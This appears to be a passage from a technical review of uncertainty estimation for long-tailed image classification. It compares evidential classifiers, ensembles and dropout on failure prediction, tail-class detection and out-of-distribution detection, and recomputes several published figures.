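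Each model also makes different mistakes, and the AUC depends on which predictions are wrong as well as on the uncertainty scores. The eight predictions from the first section, three of them wrong, gave an AUC of 80%. If a better classifier corrects only error A, which has an uncertainty of 0.90, and all the scores stay the same, accuracy rises from 63% to 75%. But the AUC falls to 7/12, or 58%, because A is now a correct prediction with high uncertainty. Even if A's uncertainty drops to 0.05, the AUC is only 75%. If the classifier instead corrects only error E, which has an uncertainty of 0.30, accuracy also rises to 75%, but the AUC rises to 92%.

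Li and Zhang's experiment on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images with an imbalance ratio of about 60, shows a similar effect in real data. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy was 69.5% accurate and had an AUC of 82.3%. The class-balanced loss raised accuracy to 73.9% but lowered the AUC to 75.2%. RF-DLC had the highest accuracy (77.7%) and the highest AUC (82.9%), although its AUC was only 0.6 points above the plain network's. The experiment did not include an evidential classifier.

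This makes the result on CIFAR-10-LT hard to interpret. TLC was less accurate than RIDE there (79.7% against 83.1%), and its evidential score had the higher AUC. The score may be better, or TLC may make additional errors that are easy to detect. Computing MCP and the evidential score from the same trained TLC model would remove this difference in errors, since both scores would be tested on the same ones.

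### Newer evidential methods

Yoon and Kim tested flexible EDL, their mixture of Dirichlets, on CIFAR-10-LT at imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. They used a VGG-16 network and compared flexible EDL with four other evidential methods and Monte Carlo dropout. One of the evidential methods, I-EDL, adjusts the training to each image using Fisher information, a measure of how informative an observation is.

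They measured failure prediction with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), treating correct predictions as the positive cases. Since even a random score's AUPR rises with accuracy, it helps to compute how much of the distance between random and perfect each score covers:

(AUPR − accuracy) / (100 − accuracy)

The table gives the published values in percent and, in the "distance covered" columns, the result of this formula.

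| Method | Accuracy, ratio 100 | AUPR | Distance covered | Accuracy, ratio 10 | AUPR | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 39.2 | 63.6 | 40 | 70.9 | 89.8 | 65 |
| Original evidential | 42.6 | 82.6 | 70 | 79.1 | 95.4 | 78 |
| I-EDL | 57.9 | 84.1 | 62 | 84.9 | 97.3 | 82 |
| R-EDL | 63.4 | 78.3 | 41 | 85.4 | 94.4 | 61 |
| DAEDL | 63.4 | 82.2 | 51 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 68 |
| Flexible EDL | 63.7 | 86.0 | 61 | 85.5 | 97.6 | 83 |

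Flexible EDL has the highest AUPR at both ratios. When AUPR is adjusted to show how much of the distance from random to perfect each method covers, however, the original method leads at ratio 100. This does not prove that its score is better, because it makes far more errors than flexible EDL, and many of them may be easy to spot. At ratio 10, flexible EDL still leads after the adjustment, but by only one point over I-EDL.

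Results on balanced data may not carry over to data with unequal classes. On balanced CIFAR-10, R-EDL, the variant with an adjustable prior weight, had a higher AUPR than the original method. With unequal classes, its AUPR was lower than the original's at both imbalance ratios, although its accuracy was higher.

Yoon and Kim rank flexible EDL's predictions by its aleatoric uncertainty instead of the uncertainty mass u, and score each other method as its original paper did. The results therefore compare complete methods and are weak evidence about u itself. Dropout is the only non-evidential method in the long-tailed test, which leaves out MCP and deep ensembles. The values cover all classes together, so a method could have a high AUPR while failing on the smallest classes.

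Yang, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning*, adjust the KL penalty while the classifier trains. A small controller network receives information such as the current accuracy, loss and average evidence. It then sets a penalty weight between 0 and 10 and a prior strength for each class. The controller earns a reward when accuracy rises and when two error measures fall. One is ECE, and the other is misclassification uncertainty error (MUE):

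MUE = ½ × (share of right predictions above the threshold + share of wrong predictions at or below it)

The threshold is the uncertainty value that makes MUE as small as possible. Guessing gives 50%. Yang and colleagues also report retained accuracy, the accuracy on predictions at or below that threshold. On CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100, they compared their method with the original evidential classifier and RED, which changes the form of the KL penalty:

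| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, smallest class | ECE | MUE | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential | 51.1 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 36.2 | 63.4 |
| RED | 53.2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 36.2 | 65.3 |
| Controller | 59.1 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 28.5 | 84.4 |

The controller's accuracy in this table is the mean of its ten class accuracies. Yang and colleagues report 64.1%, which does not match those ten values. They also write that their method beats the other two on every metric, but its ECE is more than five times that of either one.

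At least some of the classifier's predictions must be badly underconfident, because overconfidence alone cannot explain an ECE of 49.4%. If the classifier were 100% confident in every prediction, its ECE would be 41% at an accuracy of 59.1%, or 36% at 64.1%. A strong KL penalty could cause the underconfidence.

The two error rates behind MUE can be calculated from accuracy, MUE and retained accuracy. The original method flags about 30% of correct predictions and misses about 42% of wrong ones. The controller flags about 41% of correct predictions and misses about 16% of wrong ones, or 36% and 21% if its accuracy is 64.1%. It therefore catches a much larger share of errors but also flags more correct predictions. Some of the increase in retained accuracy comes from the classifier making fewer errors in the first place.

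Yang and colleagues' tests with fixed penalty weights on balanced CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of metric matters. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 cut MUE from 29.4% to 15.1%, meaning the uncertainty score separated right from wrong predictions much better. But accuracy fell from 59.7% to 47.3%, and retained accuracy was 81.3% at both weights, so the predictions that a user would keep were no more reliable.

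Calibration, by contrast, improved when they made ECE ten times as important in the controller's reward. ECE on balanced CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 12.8%, while accuracy and MUE each changed by about one point or less. They did not repeat this on long-tailed data, so it is unclear whether the same adjustment would correct the ECE of 49.4%.

The baselines in these papers also vary widely. On balanced CIFAR-10, the original evidential method was 59.7% accurate in Yang and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet18 and 83.6% accurate in the results that Yoon and Kim cite. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it was 51.1% accurate in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 42.6% accurate in Yoon and Kim's paper. Cui and colleagues' plain softmax network had reached 70.4% at that ratio, more than any method in either long-tailed comparison. An improvement over these weak evidential baselines may come from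 fixing their training rather than from a better measure of uncertainty.

Ju, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Tailed Recognition of Evidential Experts for Graph-level Classification*, extend the multi-expert design from images to graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. Like TLC, their method, GraphEVER, merges the opinions of several evidential experts and assigns more of them to harder inputs. They show that ordinary graph networks are overconfident on four long-tailed datasets, which is a reason to look for a better score but doesn't show that the evidential score predicts errors better.

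Class sizes in Ju and colleagues' datasets also decrease differently from those in CIFAR-LT. They set the size of the i-th largest class to n₁ × i^(−μ), where n₁ is the size of the largest class and μ controls the imbalance. With ten classes, a largest class of 5,000 examples and an imbalance ratio of 100, the second class has 1,250 examples, compared with 2,997 in CIFAR-10-LT. The largest class holds 65% of the training data, compared with 40% in CIFAR-10-LT. Two datasets with the same imbalance ratio can therefore have very different amounts of data in their medium classes, so failure-prediction results on them are not directly comparable.

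## Whether average uncertainty measures rarity or difficulty

The average uncertainty Li and colleagues report for each class could rise towards the tail because tail classes are rare or because they are harder to classify. When Baltaci and colleagues trained a plain classifier on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, the Spearman correlation between a class's test error and the inverse of its size was 0.82. A score that matched test error exactly would therefore have the same correlation with rarity, even if class size affected the score only through test error.

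*Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015), which predates evidential classifiers, shows the same overlap. It used Monte Carlo dropout to label every pixel in photographs of road scenes. Classes with higher mean uncertainty had lower accuracy and also appeared less often. Object shape could explain both patterns, because the network was uncertain near the borders of objects, and a thin object such as a pole is mostly border and fills few pixels. Accuracy was 50.8% on poles and columns and 93.8% on road.

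*Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* treats a class's dropout uncertainty as a sign of rarity and a single image's uncertainty as a sign of difficulty. The paper tests this on CIFAR-10 by removing 90% of the images from half of the classes. If the same five classes are reduced in every run, their higher uncertainty could come from having fewer images or from what those images show.

In *VICAL* (2026), a training method for long-tailed image datasets, test images from tail classes again typically have higher entropy than those from head classes. One component of the method lowers this entropy, especially for tail classes, so a class's average entropy can change while its size stays the same.

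### What ensemble averages add to class size

Baltaci and colleagues averaged ensemble entropy over each class, intending the averages to replace class size in setting training weights. These averages had a correlation of 0.92 with test error, compared with 0.82 for inverse class size.

The paper's three classes with 323, 66 and 12 training images have similar errors, which illustrates why class size is the worse predictor of error. These classes should be "boy", "mushroom" and either "turtle" or "wardrobe", given the formula for class sizes and the alphabetical order of CIFAR-100's classes. The dataset also has classes for girls, men and babies, so boys can be hard to recognise even with 323 examples.

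A partial correlation shows how much two quantities still have in common after accounting for a third. With U for average uncertainty, E for test error and R for rarity (inverse class size), the partial correlation of uncertainty and error at equal class size is

ρ(UE·R) = [ρ(UE) − ρ(UR) × ρ(ER)] / √[(1 − ρ(UR)²)(1 − ρ(ER)²)]

Baltaci and colleagues do not report ρ(UR), the correlation between uncertainty and rarity. But three rankings of the same classes constrain each other, and the two published correlations mean that ρ(UR) must lie between 0.53 and 0.98. Several values in that range give:

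| Uncertainty and rarity | Uncertainty and error, at equal size | Uncertainty and rarity, at equal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.89 | −0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The middle column is at least 0.73 across the possible range, so ensemble uncertainty contains a good deal of information about error that class size does not. The last column can take any value from −1 to 1, so the published results do not show whether rare classes have higher uncertainty than frequent classes with the same error.

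In one of two further tests on CIFAR-10-LT, Baltaci and colleagues raised the imbalance ratio from 1 to 50, which shrinks the smallest class from 5,000 images to 100 and leaves the largest unchanged. The uncertainty of the small classes rose relative to that of the large ones. Each value is a class's share of the total uncertainty, so when the small classes' shares rose, the large classes' shares had to fall, even if their uncertainty stayed the same. Removing images also makes a class harder to recognise, so this test cannot show whether uncertainty rose because the classes were smaller or because the model made more errors on them.

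The other test duplicated training images from the small classes. Copies add no information, so a good measure of how well the data represent a class should hardly change. A duplication strength between 0 and 1 set how far sampling moved towards equal classes. If the largest class originally had 50 times as many images as the smallest, it would be sampled 50 times as often at strength 0, seven times as often at 0.5 and equally often at 1. Inverse class size changed sharply when copies counted as images, but average uncertainty changed less, especially above a strength of 0.3.

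This test would also be informative for evidential classifiers, because in the simplified model of their training, repeated images lower u as much as new ones do.

The pattern also seems to hold outside ensembles. Baltaci and colleagues computed class averages on CIFAR-10-LT with DUQ, the distance-based method of van Amersfoort and colleagues. The trend across classes was similar, though DUQ gave slightly more weight to the rare ones. They report no correlation between the DUQ averages and test error, so the extra weight is not evidence that DUQ follows error more closely.

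### Classes of equal size

Baltaci and colleagues built the SVCI-20 dataset to rule out class size as an explanation for differences in average uncertainty. It combines the ten object classes of CIFAR-10 with the ten digit classes of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and has the same number of training images for every class. The digits are easier to classify. Baltaci and colleagues cite a network that had an error rate of 7.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on SVHN when trained on each full dataset.

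The error rate was higher on the objects than on the digits, and the gap grew as all classes lost training data equally. It was about 9 percentage points with 1,000 training images per class and about 20 points with 50. An equal shortage of data can therefore raise the error rate much more for some classes than for others.

Average uncertainty in SVCI-20 was generally higher for the object classes than for the digit classes, although all classes were equally common. Someone who took high uncertainty as a sign of rarity would wrongly conclude that the dataset had fewer images of objects than of digits. However, the comparison is mainly between two groups, objects and house numbers, which differ in many ways besides difficulty. Baltaci and colleagues do not report how closely uncertainty followed error within each group.

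They also split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts for the version with 100 images per class, and found that most of it was aleatoric. For a class with probability p, the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the five networks, and the epistemic part is the variance of p across them. This calculation can make the epistemic part very small. If the networks assign probabilities of 60%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 80% to a class, the aleatoric part is 0.206 and the epistemic part is 0.004.

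All five networks also learn from the same images, so they can agree on an answer that the data don't adequately support. The plain classifier's test error fell from 46.2% with 50 images per class to 22.0% with 250, so a lack of data caused many of its errors. The large aleatoric share is good evidence that each network's predictions were uncertain, but weak evidence that more data would not have helped.

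### The closest evidence for evidential scores

The SVCI-20 results come from ensembles. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yoon and Kim ran an equivalent test of evidential scores in their long-tailed experiments. *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (2026), a paper on long-tailed aerial and satellite images, nevertheless uses the evidential score K/S to measure epistemic uncertainty, which it associates with insufficient training data.

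An evidential classifier for wildfire smoke shows why class averages alone cannot support that interpretation. Chodavarapu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery*, reports the average u for each of three classes on test images:

| Smoke | Share of all images | Test error | Average u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 55.8% | 3% | 0.043 |
| Heavy | 37.5% | 5% | 0.095 |
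| Moderate | 6.6% | 91% | 0.187 |

The classes rank in the same order by rarity, error and uncertainty. Chodavarapu attributes the high uncertainty for moderate smoke both to its ambiguous appearance and to a lack of training evidence, and the table fits either explanation. Moderate smoke is the rarest class. It is also the only one that borders two others, because the labels come from an estimate of smoke density and moderate smoke is the middle range.

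The error rate rises from 5% for heavy smoke to 91% for moderate smoke, but average u only doubles, to 0.187. With three classes, a u of 0.187 corresponds to about 13 units of evidence, so the network often assigned substantial evidence to the wrong class when it classified moderate smoke.

Harder images do not always have a higher u either. When Chodavarapu added mild artificial cloud to the test images, accuracy fell to about 44% and average u fell from 0.074 to 0.032. The network confidently classified thick cloud as heavy smoke, which it resembles.

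### Changing the size of a known class

Varying the number of training examples in a class while keeping the test set the same is a more direct test of the effect of class size. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) did this in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* with three estimators: an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across the ensemble's members, or across 100 passes for the other two methods.

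Saran and colleagues' first dataset records gene activity in four types of bone-marrow cells. The balanced training set had about 2,700 cells of each type. For the imbalanced set, they cut the number of erythroblasts, which develop into red blood cells, from 2,673 to 587 and increased the number of cells of the other three types. The table gives the change in median uncertainty for each predicted cell type, averaged over five runs. A change of +1 means the median doubled, and −1 means it halved.

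| Cell type | Training cells after the change | Bayesian network | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythroblasts | 587 | +5.6 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Activated CD4+ T cells | 3,487 | +2.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Natural killer cells | 4,515 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| CD14+ monocytes | 7,444 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −0.8 |

For all three methods, the class that lost data became the most uncertain relative to the others. The median Spearman correlation between the change in class size and the change in uncertainty was −0.8 for the Bayesian network and dropout, and −1.0 for the ensemble. With only four classes, one in six random orderings would give −0.8 or lower, and Saran and colleagues treat these values as descriptive.

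The methods differ much more in how much uncertainty changed than in their correlations. Erythroblast uncertainty rose to almost 50 times its original level with the Bayesian network, slightly more than doubled with the ensemble, and did not change with dropout. Overall accuracy stayed at 95% or above throughout, so a general rise in errors does not explain the Bayesian network's increase.

The result depends on how the scores are grouped. Saran and colleagues also took the standard deviation of each type's probability over all test cells, regardless of the predicted type. On that measure, the Bayesian network's uncertainty rose most for activated T cells, which had gained training data, and the ensemble's uncertainty about erythroblasts fell.

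Even before the change in class sizes, the ensemble gave activated T cells much higher uncertainty than the other cell types. They made up a quarter of the balanced test set but 93% of the most uncertain tenth of predictions. Only 0.6% of the predictions in that tenth were wrong, compared with 1.1% overall. The high uncertainty for this class therefore indicated neither rarity nor a high error rate.

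In the second dataset, the task is to predict which of three proteins binds to a short stretch of RNA. Here Saran and colleagues created the imbalance by adding data to the larger classes:

| Protein | Training sequences, balanced | Imbalanced | Bayesian network | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QKI | 816 | 825 | +4.6 | −2.0 | +6.7 |
| PUM2 | about 890 | 2,504 | +0.9 | −6.4 | +1.1 |
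| MBNL1 | about 890 | 9,063 | −1.5 | −10.5 | −2.7 |

QKI had almost the same number of training sequences in both versions, but its share of the training data fell from about a third to 7%. Its uncertainty became about 24 times as high with the Bayesian network and about 100 times as high with dropout, so these scores responded to how common the class was relative to the others, not simply to how much data it had. With the ensemble, uncertainty fell for every protein, but least for QKI.

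Saran and colleagues also trained a Bayesian network on 27 proteins whose natural class sizes ranged from 148 to 7,354 sequences. Median uncertainty, grouped by predicted protein, had a correlation of −0.59 with class size. When sequences were grouped by true protein, the share with an uncertainty below 0.1 in the test set had a weaker correlation with class size of 0.31, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

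Here too, some of the rarest classes are also difficult to classify. Three of the five smallest are parts of the same protein complex, eIF3, and the network confused parts of that complex with each other up to 16 times as often as expected.

The published figures for the 27 proteins allow a rough partial correlation, using average precision to measure how well the network recognises each protein. Controlling for average precision reduces the correlation between class size and the share of low-uncertainty sequences from 0.31 to about zero. But average precision also depends on class size, since random scores would get about 16% for the largest class and 0.4% for the smallest. Controlling for it therefore removes some of the effect of size too.

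### An experiment to separate size from difficulty

The cell experiment is evidence that class size affects average uncertainty, at least relative to other classes. In SVCI-20, average uncertainty differs widely between classes of the same size, so a high average does not show that a class is small. Neither experiment measures how much size and difficulty each contribute to an evidential score.

An experimenter could test whether average uncertainty measures rarity or difficulty by randomly reassigning the class sizes of CIFAR-100-LT in each training run. For every class and run, they would record the number of training images, the test error and the average uncertainty u on test images.

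Comparing each class with itself across runs would remove the effect of its content, which stays fixed. Class size could still affect average uncertainty, u, through error, because a class with fewer images is usually harder to recognise. The partial correlation between u and rarity, controlling for error, tests whether rarity has any further effect. It would be near 0 if u depended only on error, and near 1 if u depended only on class size.

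Noise in the measured errors could distort this result. With 100 test images, an error rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Adjusting for errors measured this roughly cannot fully remove the link between size and error, and what remains could look like a separate effect of size. For small classes, the images left out of training could serve as extra test images.

Holding error equal also changes which classes the calculation compares. A rare class with the same error as a frequent one is usually inherently easier, so a rare "wardrobe" class may be compared with a frequent "boy" class. If u responds strongly to similar-looking classes, the rare class could have the lower u. The partial correlation could then be negative even though removing images from any class raises its u. A second calculation should therefore hold constant each class's error on balanced data, which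 does not depend on how many training images the class gets in a given run.

Extra runs could restore the small classes to their original size by duplicating their remaining images. If average u fell as much as it did with new images, it would depend on the amount of training on a class rather than the amount of information about it.

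## Why a class average does not identify a tail-class input

Li and colleagues inferred from their class averages that low uncertainty indicates a head class and high uncertainty a tail class. This rule would work for a single image only if most tail-class images had higher uncertainty than most other images, and their tail-detection results suggest that they do not.

### The tail-detection results

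In this test, the AUC is the chance that a random tail-class image has a higher uncertainty than a random image from a head or medium class. Li and colleagues used u for TLC and maximum class probability (MCP) for six other methods. The AUCs, in percent, were:

| Dataset | TLC, 2 experts | TLC, 3 experts | TLC, 4 experts | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 55.6 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 36.3–56.2 |
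| CIFAR-100-LT | 36.8 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 35.4–37.2 |
| ImageNet-LT | 27.9 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 26.4–28.6 |

The best version of TLC led the best other method by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-LT and 0.1 points on CIFAR-100-LT, and tied with it on ImageNet-LT.

Even the 57% on CIFAR-10-LT may have little to do with rarity. The classifier makes more errors on tail-class images, and errors tend to have higher uncertainty, so a score that responded only to errors would also have an AUC above 50%. The published results allow an estimate of how far above. On CIFAR-100-LT, three-expert TLC misclassified 71.5% of tail-class images and 40.5% of the others, and its failure-prediction AUC was 77.7%. Suppose that an image's class affects its score only through whether the prediction is right. Pairs of one tail-class image and one other image then fall into three groups:

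- In 42.5% of pairs, only the tail-class prediction is wrong, and the tail-class image has the higher score 77.7% of the time.
- In 11.5% of pairs, only the other prediction is wrong, and the tail-class image has the higher score 22.3% of the time.
- In the remaining 46%, both predictions are right or both are wrong, and the chance is 50%.

Together these give a tail-detection AUC of 59%. The same calculation gives about 55% for CIFAR-10-LT and 54% for ImageNet-LT. The reported 56.9% on CIFAR-10-LT is close to what errors alone would produce, while the reported values on the other two datasets are far lower.

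Taken literally, an AUC of 36.3% means that tail-class images had the lower uncertainty in nearly two thirds of pairs. Li and colleagues do not explain this result. It could be real if the classifier confidently mistook many tail-class images for head classes. Reversed labels or a reversed score could also produce values below 50%. Correcting the reversal would turn 36.3% into 63.7% and 28.1% into 71.9%. But it would also turn the 56.9% on CIFAR-10-LT into 43.1%, so the mistake would have to affect only some of the datasets.

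The AUC may also cover only part of the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives flagged as the threshold falls. AUC usually means the area under the whole curve, but Li and colleagues cite a paper by Donna McClish (1989) about analysing a portion of it. If they counted only the part where at most half of the negatives are flagged, for example, the raw area could not exceed 50%, and 36% would be a good result. However, they cite the same paper for failure prediction, where their values reach 88% and look like ordinary full areas.

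The README in Li and colleagues' code repository does not define the tail-detection measure, so it is unclear what the low values mean. All the methods are within about two points of one another on CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT, so the low values probably come from the data or the calculation, not from evidential learning. The methods can still be compared without the definition, and the evidential score has no clear advantage over MCP at identifying tail-class images on any of the three datasets.

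### When averages and individual scores disagree

Two groups can have clearly different averages even when their individual scores overlap almost completely. Suppose u is roughly normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its mean is 0.05 higher for tail-class images than for other images. With 1,000 test images per group, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.009. The difference is more than five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

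For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With d = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the AUC is only 57%. A threshold at the mean of the other images would flag 60% of tail-class images and 50% of the rest. Testing on a million images would make the difference in means even more certain, but the AUC would still be 57%. To reach 90%, the means would have to differ by 0.36.

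A tail class can have a higher average uncertainty than the other classes even when most of its images have lower uncertainty. Suppose that 60% of tail-class images have u = 0.2 and 40% have u = 0.9, while every other image has u = 0.3. The tail-class average is 0.48, which is above 0.3, but a random tail-class image has a higher score than a random other image only 40% of the time, so the AUC is 40%. The tail-class median is also lower, at 0.2 compared with 0.3 for the rest.

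A classifier could produce this pattern by assigning most tail-class images a lot of evidence for a similar head class, as in the 99-to-1 calculation, and the rest little evidence for any class. Li and colleagues report that variance rises towards the tail, which is compatible with such a split but doesn't prove it.

The score in this example is still useful for some purposes, because a threshold of 0.5 would catch 40% of tail-class images without flagging any others. The score would do well on a measure limited to low false positive rates, although its full AUC is worse than guessing. But to catch more than 40% of the tail-class images, the threshold would have to drop below 0.3 and flag every image in the test set.

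Histograms of u for each region would show which of these patterns is present. The mean and variance are not enough to distinguish them, because very different distributions can share both.

### Grouping images without their true labels

A user who has only the predicted classes would count a tail-class image under a head class whenever the classifier mistook it for one.

*Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* measures how often this happens. Its false head rate is the number of tail-class images that the classifier assigns to head classes, divided by the number of tail-class images. Li and Zhang introduced it because this kind of mistake can be the most harmful, for instance when a classifier labels a patient with a rare disease as healthy. They report these rates for CIFAR-100-LT, in percent:

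| Tail definition | Plain training | RIDE | TLC | RF-DLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 25% of classes | 45.5 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| Last 50% of classes | 73.0 | 39.5 | 41.2 | 31.3 |
| Last 75% of classes | 91.3 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 49.5 |

The labels in the first column may be wrong. If the last 75 classes are the tail and the other 25 are the head, a false head rate of 91.3% means that plain training classified at most 8.7% of tail-class images correctly. Even with no errors on the 25 head classes, its overall accuracy could not exceed 31.5%, but Li and Zhang report 38.8%. The rates would make more sense with the 25% and 75% labels swapped. In the middle row, which would be the same either way, plain training assigned almost three quarters of the images from the rarer half of the classes to the more frequent half, and TLC assigned two fifths.

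TLC's rates are close to those of RIDE, which has no evidential outputs, and to those of an ordinary ensemble of three networks trained with the LDAM loss (19.2%, 40.0% and 60.6%). Evidential training therefore did not make this mistake noticeably rarer than other multi-network methods did.

RF-DLC had the lowest rates partly because Li and Zhang used its option to penalise these mistakes more heavily, which makes it favour a tail class when it is uncertain. In the first row, this lowered the false head rate from 18.6% to 15.4%, while overall accuracy stayed at 49.9%. The penalties can reduce these mistakes without showing which images come from the tail. The false head rate also does not count head images assigned to tail classes, so it would be zero for a classifier that assigned every image to a tail class.

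Regional accuracy is the share of images that a classifier assigns to the correct region, so an error between any two regions lowers it, whatever the direction. Li and colleagues included it because they expected errors within a region to distort the uncertainty less than errors between regions. Three-expert TLC put 64.0% of CIFAR-100-LT test images in the correct region and 49.2% in the correct class. The 36.0% it put in the wrong region made up 71% of its errors. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 99 classes, about 67% would have crossed into another region, so TLC's errors did not tend to stay within a region.

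In real use, misplaced tail-class images could also be too few to change the averages much, even if their own u is high. In the training set of CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100, the rarer half of the classes has about 9% of the images. Suppose 10,000 new inputs have the same class proportions, and the classifier assigns 41% of the 900 rarer-class images, or 369, to frequent classes. If those 369 have an average u of 0.8 and the 9,100 frequent-class images have an average of 0.3, the average for the frequent classes rises only from 0.3 to 0.32.

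When the classifier correctly assigns an image to a tail class, the user can tell that the class is rare from its number of training images, without an uncertainty score. The score would be most useful for tail-class images that the classifier assigns to head classes. Li and colleagues' test mixes the two kinds, so even a high tail-detection AUC would not show that the score finds the misclassified ones. A more relevant test would take only the images assigned to head classes and measure how well u separates the tail-class images from the rest.

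### Inputs from no known class

Uncertainty can be high because an input is rare, because it resembles another class, or because it is out-of-distribution, meaning that it belongs to none of the classes in the training set. A digit classifier should output little evidence for a photograph of a dog, but it may also output little evidence for an unusual digit. With ten classes and two units of evidence for each image, u is 0.83 for both.

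Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from all the known test images. The unfamiliar images were house numbers (SVHN), extra ImageNet classes (ImageNet-open) and photographs of scenes (Places-open). The TLC column gives the range of AUCs, in percent, for two, three and four experts.

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | TLC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
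| CIFAR-10-LT | SVHN | 74.9–83.8 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | ImageNet-open | 82.8–87.0 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Places-open | 84.2–86.2 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | SVHN | 53.4–54.1 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-open | 52.9–54.6 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Places-open | 53.7–56.5 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-LT | ImageNet-open | 43.9–44.7 | 44.6 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, TLC did better than the other methods, except for the three-expert version on house numbers. On CIFAR-100-LT, no method had an AUC above 56.5%, and RIDE's was 45.9% on house numbers. On ImageNet-LT, every method did worse than guessing. A high uncertainty score from those classifiers is poor evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

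These AUCs combine all the known classes, so they can hide poor performance on tail classes. If the AUC against unfamiliar images were 95% for head classes, 85% for medium classes and 60% for tail classes, the overall AUC would be 80% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group.

*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of six existing detectors on six sets of unfamiliar images. Each detector was trained on balanced CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100. One used MCP. Another used outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to assign every class equal probability on those images. A third, NTOM, assigned unfamiliar images to an extra class.

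| Detector | AUC, balanced | AUC, long-tailed | FPR-95, balanced | FPR-95, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 85.9 | 72.3 | 52.5 | 66.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.7 | 89.9 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| NTOM | 96.9 | 92.9 | 15.0 | 29.0 |

All six detectors got worse, though some of the decline could come from the smaller training set. But Wang and colleagues also plotted the features learned by the network with outlier exposure. Images from tail classes such as "horse" and "ship" overlapped heavily with unfamiliar images, while those from head classes such as "airplane" were well separated from them. In the network trained on balanced data, unfamiliar images were well separated from every class. Wang and colleagues suggest that tail-class images get low-confidence predictions, as unfamiliar images do, because the network was trained on few examples of those classes.

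That explanation fits the tail-detection AUCs just above 50% on CIFAR-10-LT, but not the AUCs far below 50% on CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT. If tail-class images usually had low confidence on those two datasets too, they would have higher uncertainty than other known images, and the AUCs would be above 50%.

Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar overlap between CIFAR-10-LT images of horses, ships and trucks and unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100. The overlap shrank when they used a network pretrained on a small-image version of ImageNet, and shrank further when they fine-tuned it on the new data and combined each image's features with those of similar images. These are visual impressions from two-dimensional plots, but they suggest that how unfamiliar a tail-class image is to a network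 depends on what other data the network was trained on, as well as on the number of training images in the class.

Evidential classifiers also get worse at detecting unfamiliar images when the training data are imbalanced. Yoon and Kim measured how well epistemic uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 test images from unfamiliar ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the original evidential method had an AUPR of 84.2% after balanced training, 80.1% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 66.9% at a ratio of 100. Random scores would get about 50% on this pair if Yoon and Kim used both full test sets of 10,000 images each. With images of house numbers as the unfamiliar set, the AUPR fell from 79.1% to 72.2% and then to 52.0% at the same ratios. Flexible EDL did better throughout, but its AUPR on house numbers also fell, from 91.2% after balanced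 training to 62.6% at a ratio of 100.

Yoon and Kim write that a good uncertainty method for long-tailed data must distinguish rare known inputs from unfamiliar ones. Their AUPR combines images from all ten known classes, so it does not test this separately for the rare ones. The original method's accuracy also fell by about half from balanced training to an imbalance ratio of 100, so its scores may have become less reliable for frequent classes too. The balanced results for that method come from earlier papers, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

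Low uncertainty does not guarantee that an image belongs to a head class, or to any known class. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes two common mistakes: treating tail-class images as unfamiliar, and assigning unfamiliar images to head classes. Chodavarapu's smoke classifier made a mistake like the second when it confidently labelled thick cloud as heavy smoke.

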